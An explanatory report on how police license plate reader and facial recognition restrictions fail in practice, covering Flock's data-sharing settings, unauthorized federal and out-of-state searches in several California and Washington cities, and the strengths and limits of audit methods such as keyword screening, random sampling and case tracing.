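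In March 2026, people still had to apply to have the police delete their photographs, according to Iain Gould's *Big Brother can't watch what he can't see* (2026), a British solicitor's guide to the process. Someone arrested and released years ago may not know that their photograph is still on file, let alone that they can ask the police to delete it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also audited police facial recognition. Its *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave those two forces the ICO's highest rating, after auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. In August 2026, the ICO reported mixed compliance with data protection law across a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there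 is clear senior oversight for staff*.

But the ICO also told South Wales Police to document its retention periods for live facial recognition accurately and consistently. Without a consistent period, an auditor can't tell which data is overdue for deletion. The published summary doesn't mention a search for overdue images, so the high rating is stronger evidence of good procedures than of timely deletion.

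## Do the restrictions hold when another agency or a company runs the system?

A police department's policy binds its own officers, but other people can usually access the data too. A vendor stores the license plate records and runs the software, and hundreds of other agencies may have permission to search them. The restrictions can fail even if every local officer obeys them. A sharing setting can open the data to agencies that the policy excludes, or an approved agency can run searches for one that isn't approved. Departments that don't regularly inspect their partners' searches, such as the Los Angeles Police Department, could miss both problems for years.

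### How a sharing setting works

In Flock's system, each agency's cameras form a network, and the agency decides who else may search it. It can approve other agencies one by one or open the network to a whole group. "Statewide lookup" opens it to every agency in the state that has also turned the feature on, and "national lookup" does much the same across the country. An administrator turns on national lookup by ticking one box. The police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told the city council that the feature helps police track a suspected crime across state lines (Sinclair, 2025).

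In California, ticking that box can break state law. In October 2023 the state's attorney general explained that Senate Bill 34 lets police share license plate data with public agencies only if they are California state or local agencies, according to *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, a review of search logs by the civil rights group Secure Justice.

Flock gives every customer one log of its own officers' searches and another of outsiders' searches on that customer's cameras. Both logs record who searched, for what and why, but not what the search returned. In San Mateo County, California, the log of outside searches could exceed 25,000 entries a month, while an agency's log of its own searches had at most a few hundred. These figures come from *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), a report by the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government.

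### Border Patrol searches in Washington State

In July 2025, researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights began asking 48 police agencies in the state for their Flock sharing settings and search logs. They had received records from 35 by October, when they published their report. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) compares the agencies that each department had approved with the agencies that had searched its cameras.

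At least eight departments had approved US Border Patrol directly, which the researchers called "front door" access. Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten departments that hadn't approved it, through a "back door". Police in Renton, for example, had no federal agency on their list of approved partners, but their log contained Border Patrol searches from June 23, 2025, with "usbp" as the reason.

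Border Patrol ran thousands of searches like these between May and August. Some users gave "immigration" as the reason, some gave "narcotics trafficking", and others typed only "investigation". The logs therefore can't show how many searches were for civil immigration enforcement, which state law bars local police from spending resources on.

The lists of approved agencies did not reliably show who had access. Olympia, Mount Vernon, Renton and Prosser all listed only Washington agencies, but Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of Renton and Prosser. None appeared in the logs of Olympia or Mount Vernon.

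Police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they hadn't known about the searches until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the departments that had approved Border Patrol directly, so even explicit approval didn't mean that the people in charge knew about the searches. Five other cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs weren't public records because their police had never reviewed them.

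The researchers couldn't establish who had enabled the back-door access, because the records they received didn't show whether the ten departments had turned on national lookup. Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that customers had complete control over sharing and that it "never enrolls agencies in automatic data sharing". It also complained that the researchers hadn't contacted it.

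Flock's statement alone doesn't settle the question, because two months earlier its chief executive had admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies were inaccurate. Langley also disclosed that Flock had run limited pilots with Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock has since removed federal agencies from both statewide and national lookup.

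### Seventeen months in Mountain View

Mountain View, California, had a stricter policy than state law required. Even California agencies needed the police department's approval to search the city's license plate data, and about 75 had received it. In the summer of 2025, a local newspaper requested the search logs. Partly because of that request, the department then reviewed its system more closely, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

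The review found that national lookup was on for the city's first camera from August to November 2024. Federal users who searched during those months included the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and an Air Force base in Virginia. Statewide lookup was on from the start of the program until January 5, 2026. Between December 2024 and December 2025, more than 250 unapproved California agencies ran roughly 600,000 searches.

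The City of Mountain View said in its *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) that Flock had turned on the national setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. In its first public reply, Flock promised only to address the police chief's concerns. A few days later, Flock Safety (2026) said in an email to California police agencies that customers choose whom they share with and that the settings were "fully visible at all times".

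In March, Flock Safety's *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) accepted "full accountability" for unintended data sharing in the state, but added that the company's older technical logs were sometimes too limited to show the cause. It also said that Flock doesn't share customer data without explicit permission, but the company can't be sure of that in cases where it doesn't know how the sharing began.

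Even if Flock did turn on both settings, the department could have caught the problem much sooner. Police Chief Mike Canfield said his staff audited the system regularly but had mostly looked at searches by the city's own officers. The log of outside searches included searches by more than 250 agencies that the department had never approved.

Flock hadn't kept the records needed to tell whether the national searches returned any Mountain View data. The department removed the reasons for the searches from the logs it gave the newspaper, so reporters couldn't check why outside agencies had searched. Canfield said that nothing in an initial review had "jumped off the page".

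The state attorney general was suing one of the approved partners, the city of El Cajon, for allegedly sharing license plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon's police had run about 7,000 searches of Mountain View's cameras in 13 months. Mountain View removed El Cajon as a partner only after the newspaper asked about the arrangement.

Mountain View soon turned off all its cameras. Canfield wrote that he no longer had confidence in Flock, according to The Record, and the city council ended the contract in February 2026.

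In a similar case in nearby Palo Alto, The Almanac (2026) reported in April 2026 that hundreds of agencies from around the country had been able to search the city's plate data through national lookup, some of them as early as July 2023. A month before the report, a council member had credited "hard work and paranoia" for keeping the data from outsiders. Flock had turned the feature off for Palo Alto in October 2024, but the police learned about it only in December 2025. The city then had trouble arranging an independent audit, because the consulting firm that runs its auditor's office also works for Flock.

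### San Diego and Redwood City

San Diego made the same kind of mistake but caught it within three weeks. The city's contract and policy barred every outside agency from searching its plate data. According to a June 2025 memo by the San Diego Police Department (2025), "the appropriate setting was not correctly implemented" when the system launched in December 2023. Other California agencies could therefore search the data until January 17, 2024, when an internal audit found the error and Flock corrected it.

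The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) lists 12,914 searches by outside agencies, although its daily figures add up to 12,814. No federal or out-of-state agency had access at the time, and the city had between seven and 41 cameras running. The department attributed the searches to a configuration error but did not say whether its own staff or Flock had made it.

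The quick fix limited the damage, but the department was slow to tell the public. It left the episode out of the annual report it submitted in February 2025, by mistake according to its later account, and told the city's privacy board and council in June, 17 months after the audit.

The vendor's responsibility is clearer in Redwood City, where the police had asked Flock from the start to allow searches only by California law enforcement. When a reporter asked Police Chief Kristina Bell in May 2026 about several odd entries in the logs, she defended each one and said the city had seen no evidence of unauthorized access.

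Bell then ordered a full review. Staff built their own tool to analyze 10,192,450 records dating back to April 2023 and found 99 unauthorized searches (The Almanac, 2026). In 96 of them, police said, Flock had miscategorized the searching agency as California law enforcement. Flock attributed 64 cases to a "backend caching error". Flock employees had run the remaining three of the 99 searches to demonstrate the product, without the department's permission.

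A mistake in Flock's categories is harder for a police department to detect than a wrong setting. The settings page can show the correct restriction, California agencies only, while the software treats an outside agency as Californian. Bell said the department had previously checked its own settings, which was the "wrong approach".

Police in nearby El Cerrito received a similar explanation. Their *El Cerrito Police Community Bulletin* (2026) reported that Flock's system may have misidentified a federal veterans' hospital police force as a state agency.

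Flock told Redwood City it was "highly unlikely" that the 99 searches had returned any of the city's images. Bell passed this on as the best information available, but said her department could not verify the company's assessment of its own system.

### Changing the software, and suing its maker

Flock removed national lookup for all California agencies in March 2025. In June it blocked them from setting up new sharing with agencies outside the state, and later it began permanently logging every change to a sharing setting. By August 2026, El Cajon was the only California agency still sharing its plate network across state lines, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury. These technical controls fixed most of the problem in months. Senate Bill 34 had already been in force for nine years when Flock began making the changes, and many departments had broken it without noticing.

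The problem was common before the change. Secure Justice reviewed records from ten agencies in far northern California and found that out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the data of nine. The tenth, Napa, supplied only one month of logs, from April 2026. In Rohnert Park, organizations other than California's own agencies made 665,365 of the 1,924,949 outside searches, or about 35%. The totals for different cities can't be added together, because a single search can appear in the logs of thousands of agencies.

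Legal responsibility still falls mainly on the police. The grand jury noted that each agency has to configure its system to comply with the law, and only one of the 14 Flock contracts it reviewed specifically required the company to follow California's rules on plate data.

An Oakland law firm filed a class action in February 2026 that seeks to hold Flock itself responsible. The lawyers allege that the company illegally shared California drivers' data with federal and out-of-state police, including through more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data in seven months, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Flock replied that it takes legal compliance "extremely seriously" and had already disabled national lookup in California.

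### San Francisco's 299 searches

Removing national lookup stops a federal agency from searching California's cameras directly, but the agency can still ask an approved user to run the search. The University of Washington researchers called this "side door" access. They cited a local blog's report that federal agents had emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 asking for Flock searches, and that officers from several departments had run them.

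San Francisco's police had approved 319 California agencies to search their plate data. One was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a clearinghouse where local, state and federal agencies share information. During a routine audit in May 2026, police staff found that NCRIC's access had been used to run 299 searches for agencies that weren't allowed to have the data. The police and press accounts describe how this worked:

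1. About three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies asked the Western States Information Network for help. This federally funded group, based in Sacramento, provides intelligence support to police across the western states.
2. The network's analysts ran the searches using access that NCRIC had given them for night hours.
3. Each search went to San Francisco's cameras and to the systems of between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time.
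4. San Francisco's police traced the searches to NCRIC, which had permission to search.

The requesting agencies included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and Oregon's state police. They gave reasons ranging from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching, according to Mission Local (2026). A search could therefore be part of a genuine criminal investigation and still break California law because of who received the result.

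The San Francisco police cut off NCRIC's access, and Chief Derrick Lew disclosed the license plate searches to the city's Police Commission on June 17. Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*, reported that the audit covered logs from May 1, 2025, and that the searches had stopped after May 12, 2026. The analysts reportedly hadn't known that California law forbade the searches.

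"We don't know what was actually disseminated," Lew told the commission, as quoted in KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*. That is because the log doesn't show whether any camera had seen the plate. Staff could repeat an old search to see what it would have returned, but only if the system still held the sightings from that time. Even then, they wouldn't know what an analyst had passed on by phone or email, or whether the recipient had shared it again. AI developers have a similar problem because they can't see what customers do with a model's output.

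The police stressed that none of the searches mentioned immigration and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wasn't among the agencies. But the IRS was one of them, and in 2025 it had agreed to share data with ICE. There is no evidence that the IRS passed on plate data, but such a transfer wouldn't appear in San Francisco's log.

The department also pointed out that the 299 searches were only 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches in a year. That percentage partly depends on how many agencies had access and, as in Atlanta, on how well the audit could recognize forbidden searches. The analysts didn't know they were breaking the law, so they had no reason to hide who they were working for. If an analyst typed only "homicide", the auditors might not have recognized the search as forbidden.

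Flock's spokesperson said the searches didn't result from any failure of its system, and that the logs had let San Francisco find them: "This is how accountability is designed to work." The logs did help, but the same searches had gone to more than 500 other agencies, and San Francisco's police said they were the first to notice, after about a year.

The company and the police also said that no federal or out-of-state agency had ever had direct access to San Francisco's data. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice disputed this, citing more than 1.7 million searches by 3,841 agencies outside California in 2024 and 2025. EFF had complained in September 2025 that the police hadn't explained how outside agencies got that earlier access.

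In September 2026 San Francisco's Human Rights Commission found that police hadn't violated the city's sanctuary rules, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. It also found that police hadn't known about a Flock setting that gave federal agencies access (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD*).

Mayor Daniel Lurie then announced new rules that shorten data retention, require regular audits and make police link their searches to investigations (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days*). The city didn't adopt all of the commission's recommendations (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*). A privacy advocate called the changes "performative" (Sturm, 2026, *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*).

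Linking searches to investigations would probably have done little to prevent the 299 searches, since the agencies that ran them were already investigating crimes. Regular audits could help more if they include searches by partner agencies.

### Menlo Park looks again

Menlo Park, south of San Francisco, also shared its plate data with NCRIC. In May 2026 city officials said they had reviewed all searches from 2025 and found no misuse. After San Francisco's announcement, the police checked NCRIC's searches again.

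This time the police knew from San Francisco's announcement what to look for, and they examined all 214,147 searches that NCRIC had run on the city's data since February 2025. The Almanac (2026) reported that about 0.33% of the searches, or roughly 700, broke the department's policy. These searches involved federal agencies investigating violent crime, fugitives, human trafficking and crimes against children. The reviewers identified them from the reasons recorded in the log. Unless nearly all of the 700 dated from 2026, the log already contained evidence of violations when officials gave 2025 a clean review.

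The number could still be too low. The grand jury analyzed a year of California agencies' searches of one local department's data and found that 13.1% gave only "Investigation" as the reason. If the same were true of NCRIC's searches in Menlo Park, about 28,000 entries would have been too vague to judge.

The grand jury concluded that case numbers are also ineffective for checking outside agencies' searches. California's police don't share a case management system, so an auditor in Menlo Park usually can't look up another agency's file and would need that agency's cooperation to trace a search.

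This was the second time that outsiders had improperly searched Menlo Park's data. The department had earlier approved requests for access from police in Houston and a small Illinois town, before it had any cameras of its own, and then forgot to revoke that access when the system went live.

On July 9, 2026, Menlo Park revoked all its sharing agreements. Agencies that want access must now sign a new one and promise to audit their own searches. By late August, five agencies had signed, compared with the 242 that previously had access. The agreement doesn't say how often agencies must audit their searches or what an audit must include, so a partner could comply with very little effort.

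The department also began auditing outside searches every quarter. Its first quarterly audit covered 122,450 searches from April to June 2026 and found all of them compliant. That is surprising, because San Francisco's improper searches continued into May and each went to hundreds of agencies. Menlo Park may not have been one of those agencies in those weeks, or the audit may have missed the improper searches.

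### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

In New Orleans, a private group ran the cameras and the software. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance of public places. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state facility, and the department had to report its searches to the city council.

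The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police had been receiving facial recognition alerts by another route since early 2023. Project NOLA, a nonprofit, operated more than 200 cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software found a possible match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones without a state examiner checking the image first.

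The newspaper linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. Most of the police reports the newspaper obtained didn't mention facial recognition either, so a council member who read all the official records would have had little chance of discovering the program.

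Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper began requesting records, until she could be sure that the app complied with the law. A department spokesperson told the Associated Press that the police didn't own, rely on, manage or condone the use of Project NOLA's AI systems. Not owning the systems is a weak defense, because the ordinance restricted how police used facial recognition, regardless of who owned it. Officers who acted on an alert were using the result of a face search they hadn't run themselves.

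Kirkpatrick's order applied to her officers, and Project NOLA's cameras kept running. In June 2025 the city council debated an ordinance that would have let police use live facial recognition, legalizing much of what the 2022 rules were meant to prevent.

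## Which audit designs catch violations?

Menlo Park's police found about 700 forbidden searches only once they knew what to look for, so the number of violations an audit finds can depend as much on the auditor's method as on how many are in the log.

Auditors and outsiders have used seven main methods, often several at once:

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading policies and screenshots | A missing rule or a wrong setting | Anything users did |
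| Keyword screening | Forbidden purposes that officers wrote down | Vague, false or misspelled reasons |
| Random sampling | Common violations and poor paperwork | Rare violations, unless the sample is large |
| Tracing to case files | Searches with no real case behind them | Searches under a borrowed case number, unless the reviewer also checks the plate |
| Analyzing the full log | Repeated searches for one plate, odd hours, sudden bursts | A single improper search with an ordinary reason |
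| Direct access to the system | Wrong settings, overdue data, records missing from an export | Improper searches, unless the auditor also traces them |
| Publishing the log | Patterns that victims or reporters recognize | Whatever the police redact or never log |

### Two clean audits in Minnesota

The St. Paul and Minneapolis police both passed their latest state-mandated audits, but the auditors looked at very different evidence.

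St. Paul's police asked LOGIS, a consortium that provides IT services to local governments, to audit their use of license plate readers. LOGIS's *St. Paul Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Biennial Audit* (2025) covers seven parts of the statute. To check how officers used the data, LOGIS's staff read the department's policy, interviewed the people who run the system and looked at screenshots from the police. One screenshot showed that the software requires a reason and a case number for each search. The screenshot is good evidence that the control exists, but officers could still have entered made-up case numbers.

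The check on access was weaker. Minnesota law requires officers to have a factual basis for each search. To test compliance, LOGIS read the policy, interviewed staff, confirmed that the department had rules for data breaches and looked at a screenshot of the 60-day retention setting. The retention setting doesn't show whether an officer had grounds for a search. The police also supplied their latest public log, but LOGIS doesn't describe checking any individual search.

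Six months later LOGIS audited the suburb of Minnetonka. The *Minnetonka Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Biennial Audit* (2026) lists the same seven tests and the same result for each, "No exceptions found". A department with a suitable policy and the right settings would almost always pass this kind of audit, whatever its officers were searching for.

City auditors in Minneapolis could log in to the police license plate reader system and examine the records themselves instead of relying on what the police chose to show them. They found that the police gave access only to staff with investigative or analytical jobs and verified their training first, although the written procedures for this were incomplete. A reviewer who read only the policy would have seen that it met the statute and might not have checked any further.

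St. Paul's audit is evidence that the department had the required rules and settings at the time of the screenshots. Minneapolis's audit is also evidence about the stored records, because the auditors inspected them directly. But neither audit gives much assurance that officers had a lawful reason for each search, since neither report describes comparing searches with case files.

### Searching for forbidden words

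Keyword screening is fast enough to cover every search in a log. EFF used it on released logs and found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in license plate searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. There were only hundreds of these searches, so a small random sample of the nationwide logs would probably have missed them.

A reviewer who searches by keyword has to guess the right words, though. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) describes how reporters asked Atlanta's police about license plate searches with the reasons "ERO assist" and "track alien". ERO is the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people. The police looked for both phrases and reported no results. The reporters had got the second phrase slightly wrong, but their records did show that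 people with Atlanta police accounts had searched for immigrants. Looking for shorter terms, such as "ERO" and "alien", would have been a better test.

Misspellings cause similar trouble. When RANGE Media analyzed 2.3 million searches of Spokane County's cameras in Washington State, its reporters had to count "drigs" and "drygs" to find all the searches about drugs.

Vague reasons are a bigger problem because no list of forbidden words will catch them. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that in one nationwide log of 11.4 million searches, about 14.5% had only the word "investigation" as a reason, and 22,743 had only dots. Officers who know which words trigger a review can also avoid them. Keyword screening is therefore best at catching officers who don't know they are breaking a rule or don't expect anyone to check.

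### How large does a random sample need to be?

If a share *p* of all searches are violations and an auditor draws *n* searches at random, the chance of drawing at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Atlanta's audit provides a plausible value for *p*. The police flagged 79 of 115,578 searches, or about 0.07%. Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reported the city's warning that a flagged search isn't necessarily a violation. But suppose all 79 were violations and there were no others. The chance of drawing at least one would be:

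| Searches in the sample | Chance of drawing a violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,400 | 95% |

An auditor who checked 100 searches would therefore find no violations 93% of the time. Finding one would show only that violations exist. Estimating how common they are would take a much larger sample.

Police in Alameda, California, have a policy of checking at least ten of their license plate reader searches a year. They checked exactly ten in 2024, out of 1,637, and ten again in 2025, out of 10,413. A local blogger calls the audit a good-faith effort but "ceremonial", and points out that the share of searches checked fell sharply (The Morning Bun, 2026, *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard*). The bigger problem is that ten was too few in both years, because the chance that a sample includes a violation depends almost entirely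 on the sample's size, not its share of the log. Even if 5% of Alameda's searches were improper, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

New Jersey requires each police agency to check at least 1% of its plate reader activity, or at least five searches if it ran fewer than 100. This works reasonably well for a big department, but one with 2,000 searches has to check only 20. The reviewer confirms that the log has a valid username, date, purpose, justification and report number for each search, and a supervisor's approval where the rules require it.

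Polhemus (2024), in *2023 Audit of Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Data*, compiled the first statewide results, covering the second half of 2023. All 517 agencies certified that they had done the audit, and together they reported two significant violations. In one, detectives had shared a username. In the other, someone had run searches from an administrator account without report numbers and marked them "testing" or "training". The agencies later decided that the searches themselves were justified in both cases, so they reported no purpose violations. The next year's audit also identified two significant violations, according to WRNJ Radio's *New Jersey releases 2024 audit of license plate reader data*.

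The significance of finding no violations depends on how many searches the agencies checked. Polhemus writes that they audited "hundreds of thousands". If they checked 200,000 and New Jersey's officers broke the rules as often as Atlanta's flags suggest, those searches should have included about 137 violations. Finding none would mean that misuse was much rarer in New Jersey or that the reviewers didn't recognize it. But if 200,000 was the total from which the agencies drew their 1% samples, they checked only about 2,000 and could expect one or two violations, so finding none wouldn't be surprising.

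The state's directive also required each agency's coordinator to certify that the random check "revealed no misuse". This wording was set before anyone had done the check, so a coordinator who found misuse could not truthfully certify it.

### Why tracing matters

The formula holds only if the auditor recognizes every violation in the sample. An auditor who accepts "investigation" as a reason will pass an improper search even when that search is in the sample.

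If the auditor recognizes only a share *r* of the violations, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*, where *p* is the violation rate and *n* is the number of searches sampled. At Atlanta's rate, an auditor who recognizes one violation in five has a 45% chance of catching one in a sample of 4,400, compared with 95% for an auditor who recognizes them all. Reaching 95% would take about 22,000 searches, and an auditor who recognizes no violations would miss them even after reading all 115,578.

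An auditor is much more likely to recognize a violation after tracing the search to its case file. The auditor uses the case number to confirm that the case was open at the time, that the officer had some reason to work on it, and that the plate, or a vehicle like it, appears in the file. Without that last check, an officer could cite a real burglary case when searching for his ex-wife's car. Some legitimate searches will also fail these checks, for instance if a tip led nowhere and nobody wrote it up, so the auditor still has to ask the officer before calling a search improper.

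Tracing 4,400 searches at ten minutes each would take about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A department could save time by tracing only a few hundred searches chosen at random, plus any others that look suspicious. The random sample would give a rough estimate of how often case numbers are missing or false, and the suspicious searches would be more likely to reveal serious misuse.

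### Looking for patterns in the whole log

Serious misuse often consists of many searches for the same person, as in Milwaukee. An analyst can find this pattern more easily by grouping the full log by officer and plate than by drawing a sample.

New Zealand's police tried a national version in 2022. They cross-checked the logs of more than 350,000 plate requests over three and a half years against other police data. New Zealand Police's *Follow-up audit of Police staff use of Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2024) reports signs of possible misuse by about one in every 1,000 users, which would be about six of the 6,150 people authorized at the time.

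In the 2024 follow-up, a data scientist led an analysis of searches by plate, and the auditors checked whether the heaviest users' jobs explained their searches. Most worked in intelligence, surveillance, frontline policing or organized crime investigation, which the auditors thought made sense. The stated reasons for searches were less useful because officers had entered more than 7,500 different ones. The published report gives no new figure for misuse.

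On one of the two systems that police use, vehicles searched more than once in a month made up 14% of searches in 2023/24, down from 23% four years earlier. This is some evidence against widespread tracking, but it can't rule out a few officers stalking people. Officers on that system searched an average of 2,784 vehicles more than once each month, and an officer tracking his ex-wife's car would add only one vehicle to that count.

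Flock's Audit Assistance, launched in April 2026, automates this kind of review. The software compares searches with an agency's normal use and alerts the agency to unusual ones, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). If misuse is common in a department, however, the software may treat it as normal.

In August, Savannah's police fired six employees whose misuse the alerts had uncovered. Flock also credits the alerts with revealing the misuse in Albany, Georgia. The charges there suggest that a review can catch small-scale misuse as well as stalking. One officer faced 11 counts of misusing plate data, but three others whom the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) listed faced only one or two each.

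How much the software misses is much harder to measure. The ACLU (2026) argued that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock's tools catch 95% of them or 5%. Flock could let an independent evaluator test this by having volunteers run harmless searches that imitate stalking and counting how many the software flags. The evaluator could also investigate a random sample of unflagged searches to check for real misuse that the software missed.

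False alarms are a smaller concern because a flag only starts a review. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a defense lawyer and the head of Atlanta's police union both worried that the software would flag officers for typing errors, but case files should clear an officer who mistyped a plate. This works only if the department reviews the flags properly. McDonough's police reviewed their own 32 flags and cleared them all, WSB-TV reported, so outsiders have only the department's word that it got them right.

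Analyzing the full log also works only if the log is complete. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) found gaps in five months of the released logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, and hundreds of entries with duplicate IDs. Secure Justice received incomplete logs of outside searches from three of its ten agencies and warned that the true numbers there were probably higher. Auditors with direct access to the system can check for missing entries by exporting the log themselves and comparing it with the version the police supplied.

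### Stopping a search before it happens

Audits find misuse only after an officer has seen the data. On August 13, 2026, about a week after The Washington Post's investigation, Flock announced changes meant to prevent more of it. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out the main ones:

- All police customers must use Audit Assistance by the end of the year. More than a third had already adopted it.
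- The system will suspend users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator reviews it.
- Every police search will need a case code by the end of the year. Officers can bypass this in an emergency, but the system will flag each such search for review.
- Agencies can choose which types of offense other agencies may search their cameras for.
- The default retention period falls from 30 days to seven.

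The case code could be the most important change if Flock's software checks that it matches a real case. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) described it as a code from the department's own records system, but Sarasota Magazine (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the software would check it. A check would stop officers from inventing a number. They would have to use one from a real case, which would leave evidence for an auditor to trace. Without a check, officers may enter meaningless text, as they did at one Oregon department, where they entered "investigation" 111 times and "hehehe" 20 times in a required field.

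The lockout could limit the damage from stalking, since it would cut off the officer without waiting for a monthly audit. At first, the company was still considering the lockout, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. The same article reported that in some towns the police chief is Flock's administrator. A chief who was locked out for following his ex-girlfriend could then decide whether to restore his own access.

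Offense filters depend on what the officer enters. Flock already had a filter that blocked searches containing forbidden words, but the ACLU objected that officers could get around it by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". In December 2025 Flock began requiring users to choose an offense type from a menu, which it said would make audit reports clearer and guard against prohibited uses. This menu has the same weakness as Austin's, because an officer helping a federal agent find an immigrant could choose "stolen vehicle".

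Shorter retention limits misuse even when an officer lies about why he is searching. If the cameras' sightings are deleted after a week, he can look back over only a week of his ex-wife's movements instead of a month. He could still search every day and keep notes, but that would leave a more obvious pattern in the log. Langley wrote that police run more than 90% of searches without a full plate within a week, so shorter retention may hinder investigations only modestly.

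But the new default won't apply to existing customers, who keep their current periods unless they change them. Customers who adopt the seven-day period also get a feature for saving data as evidence in a particular case. The ACLU called the shorter default a possible step in the right direction, but worried that the feature might preserve far more than the evidence police need.

Security Management, a trade publication, noted that many of the changes will depend on customers enforcing them. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project welcomed the case number requirement but thought it should be law rather than one company's decision. He also advised against replacing human audits with Flock's software until there was evidence that the software worked.

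A supervisor's approval is stricter than any of these controls. A second person has to consider the reason before the search, and shares the blame if the search is improper. Requiring approval for every plate search would be slow, since Atlanta's supervisors would have had to approve more than 115,000 of them in 2026. A department could require it just for repeated searches of the same plate, which are less common and more suspicious. Approval can also become a formality, as in Long Beach, where county staff approved hundreds of face searches that had no case number.

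### Detroit's nine searches

Detroit has controls before and after a face search. Its police used facial recognition for nearly two years without a policy, until the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved one in 2019. The policy limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and bans them at protests. An analyst must verify any match, and a supervisor must approve the verification.

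These rules didn't prevent mistakes. In February 2023 police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had also wrongly arrested, added rules that bar them from arresting someone based on a match alone, or putting that person in a lineup without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

The lineup rule closed an important loophole. In Williams's case, police showed six photographs to a store employee who hadn't been present at the theft, and the employee picked Williams. His photograph was included only because the software had suggested him, so the identification wasn't the separate piece of evidence it appeared to be.

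Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024, according to BridgeDetroit. The 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the settlement's rules, which it adopted in August 2024.

Those rules can't explain all of the drop in searches, because police were already using the software less before the new policy, perhaps because of the lawsuits and bad publicity. Even if police had run all 28 of the 2024 searches before August, that would be a rate of 48 a year, about half the 2023 rate. The rules may well have caused much of the later fall, since a match is less useful if detectives need independent evidence before they can act on it.

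Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest. But the drop in searches doesn't show that the remaining nine complied with the policy, or that police aren't identifying faces in some other way. Michigan's state police can run searches for local departments. Detroit's police say they include these in their monthly reports to the board, but when BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many there had been, the state police quoted $1,000 for the records. An auditor could compare the state's log with Detroit's reports.

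After New Zealand's police issued new instructions on using plate readers to track vehicles with live alerts, officers' requests for alerts fell from about 200 a month to between 20 and 30. Auditors checked whether officers were repeatedly searching for the same plates instead, and found that the share of repeat searches hadn't risen.

With only nine searches a year, Detroit could trace every one to its case file in a day or two. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The department said it had finished that audit but couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. Those findings would be much better evidence of compliance than the number of searches.

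### Who should do the audit?

Access to the logs can matter more than independence for spotting violations. LOGIS's auditors were independent of St. Paul's police but saw mainly what the police gave them. In Jerome County, Idaho, a lieutenant in the sheriff's own office noticed many "test" searches in the Flock log that he couldn't explain, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle*.

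An auditor's independence matters more once someone has found a possible violation. A lieutenant who reports his sheriff risks his career, and a chief who clears his own officers has an interest in the result. New Jersey's agencies audit themselves, but they must keep their samples for three years, and county or state coordinators can audit the agencies at any time. A bill in the state legislature would have required county prosecutors or the attorney general to audit every agency each year, but it died in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

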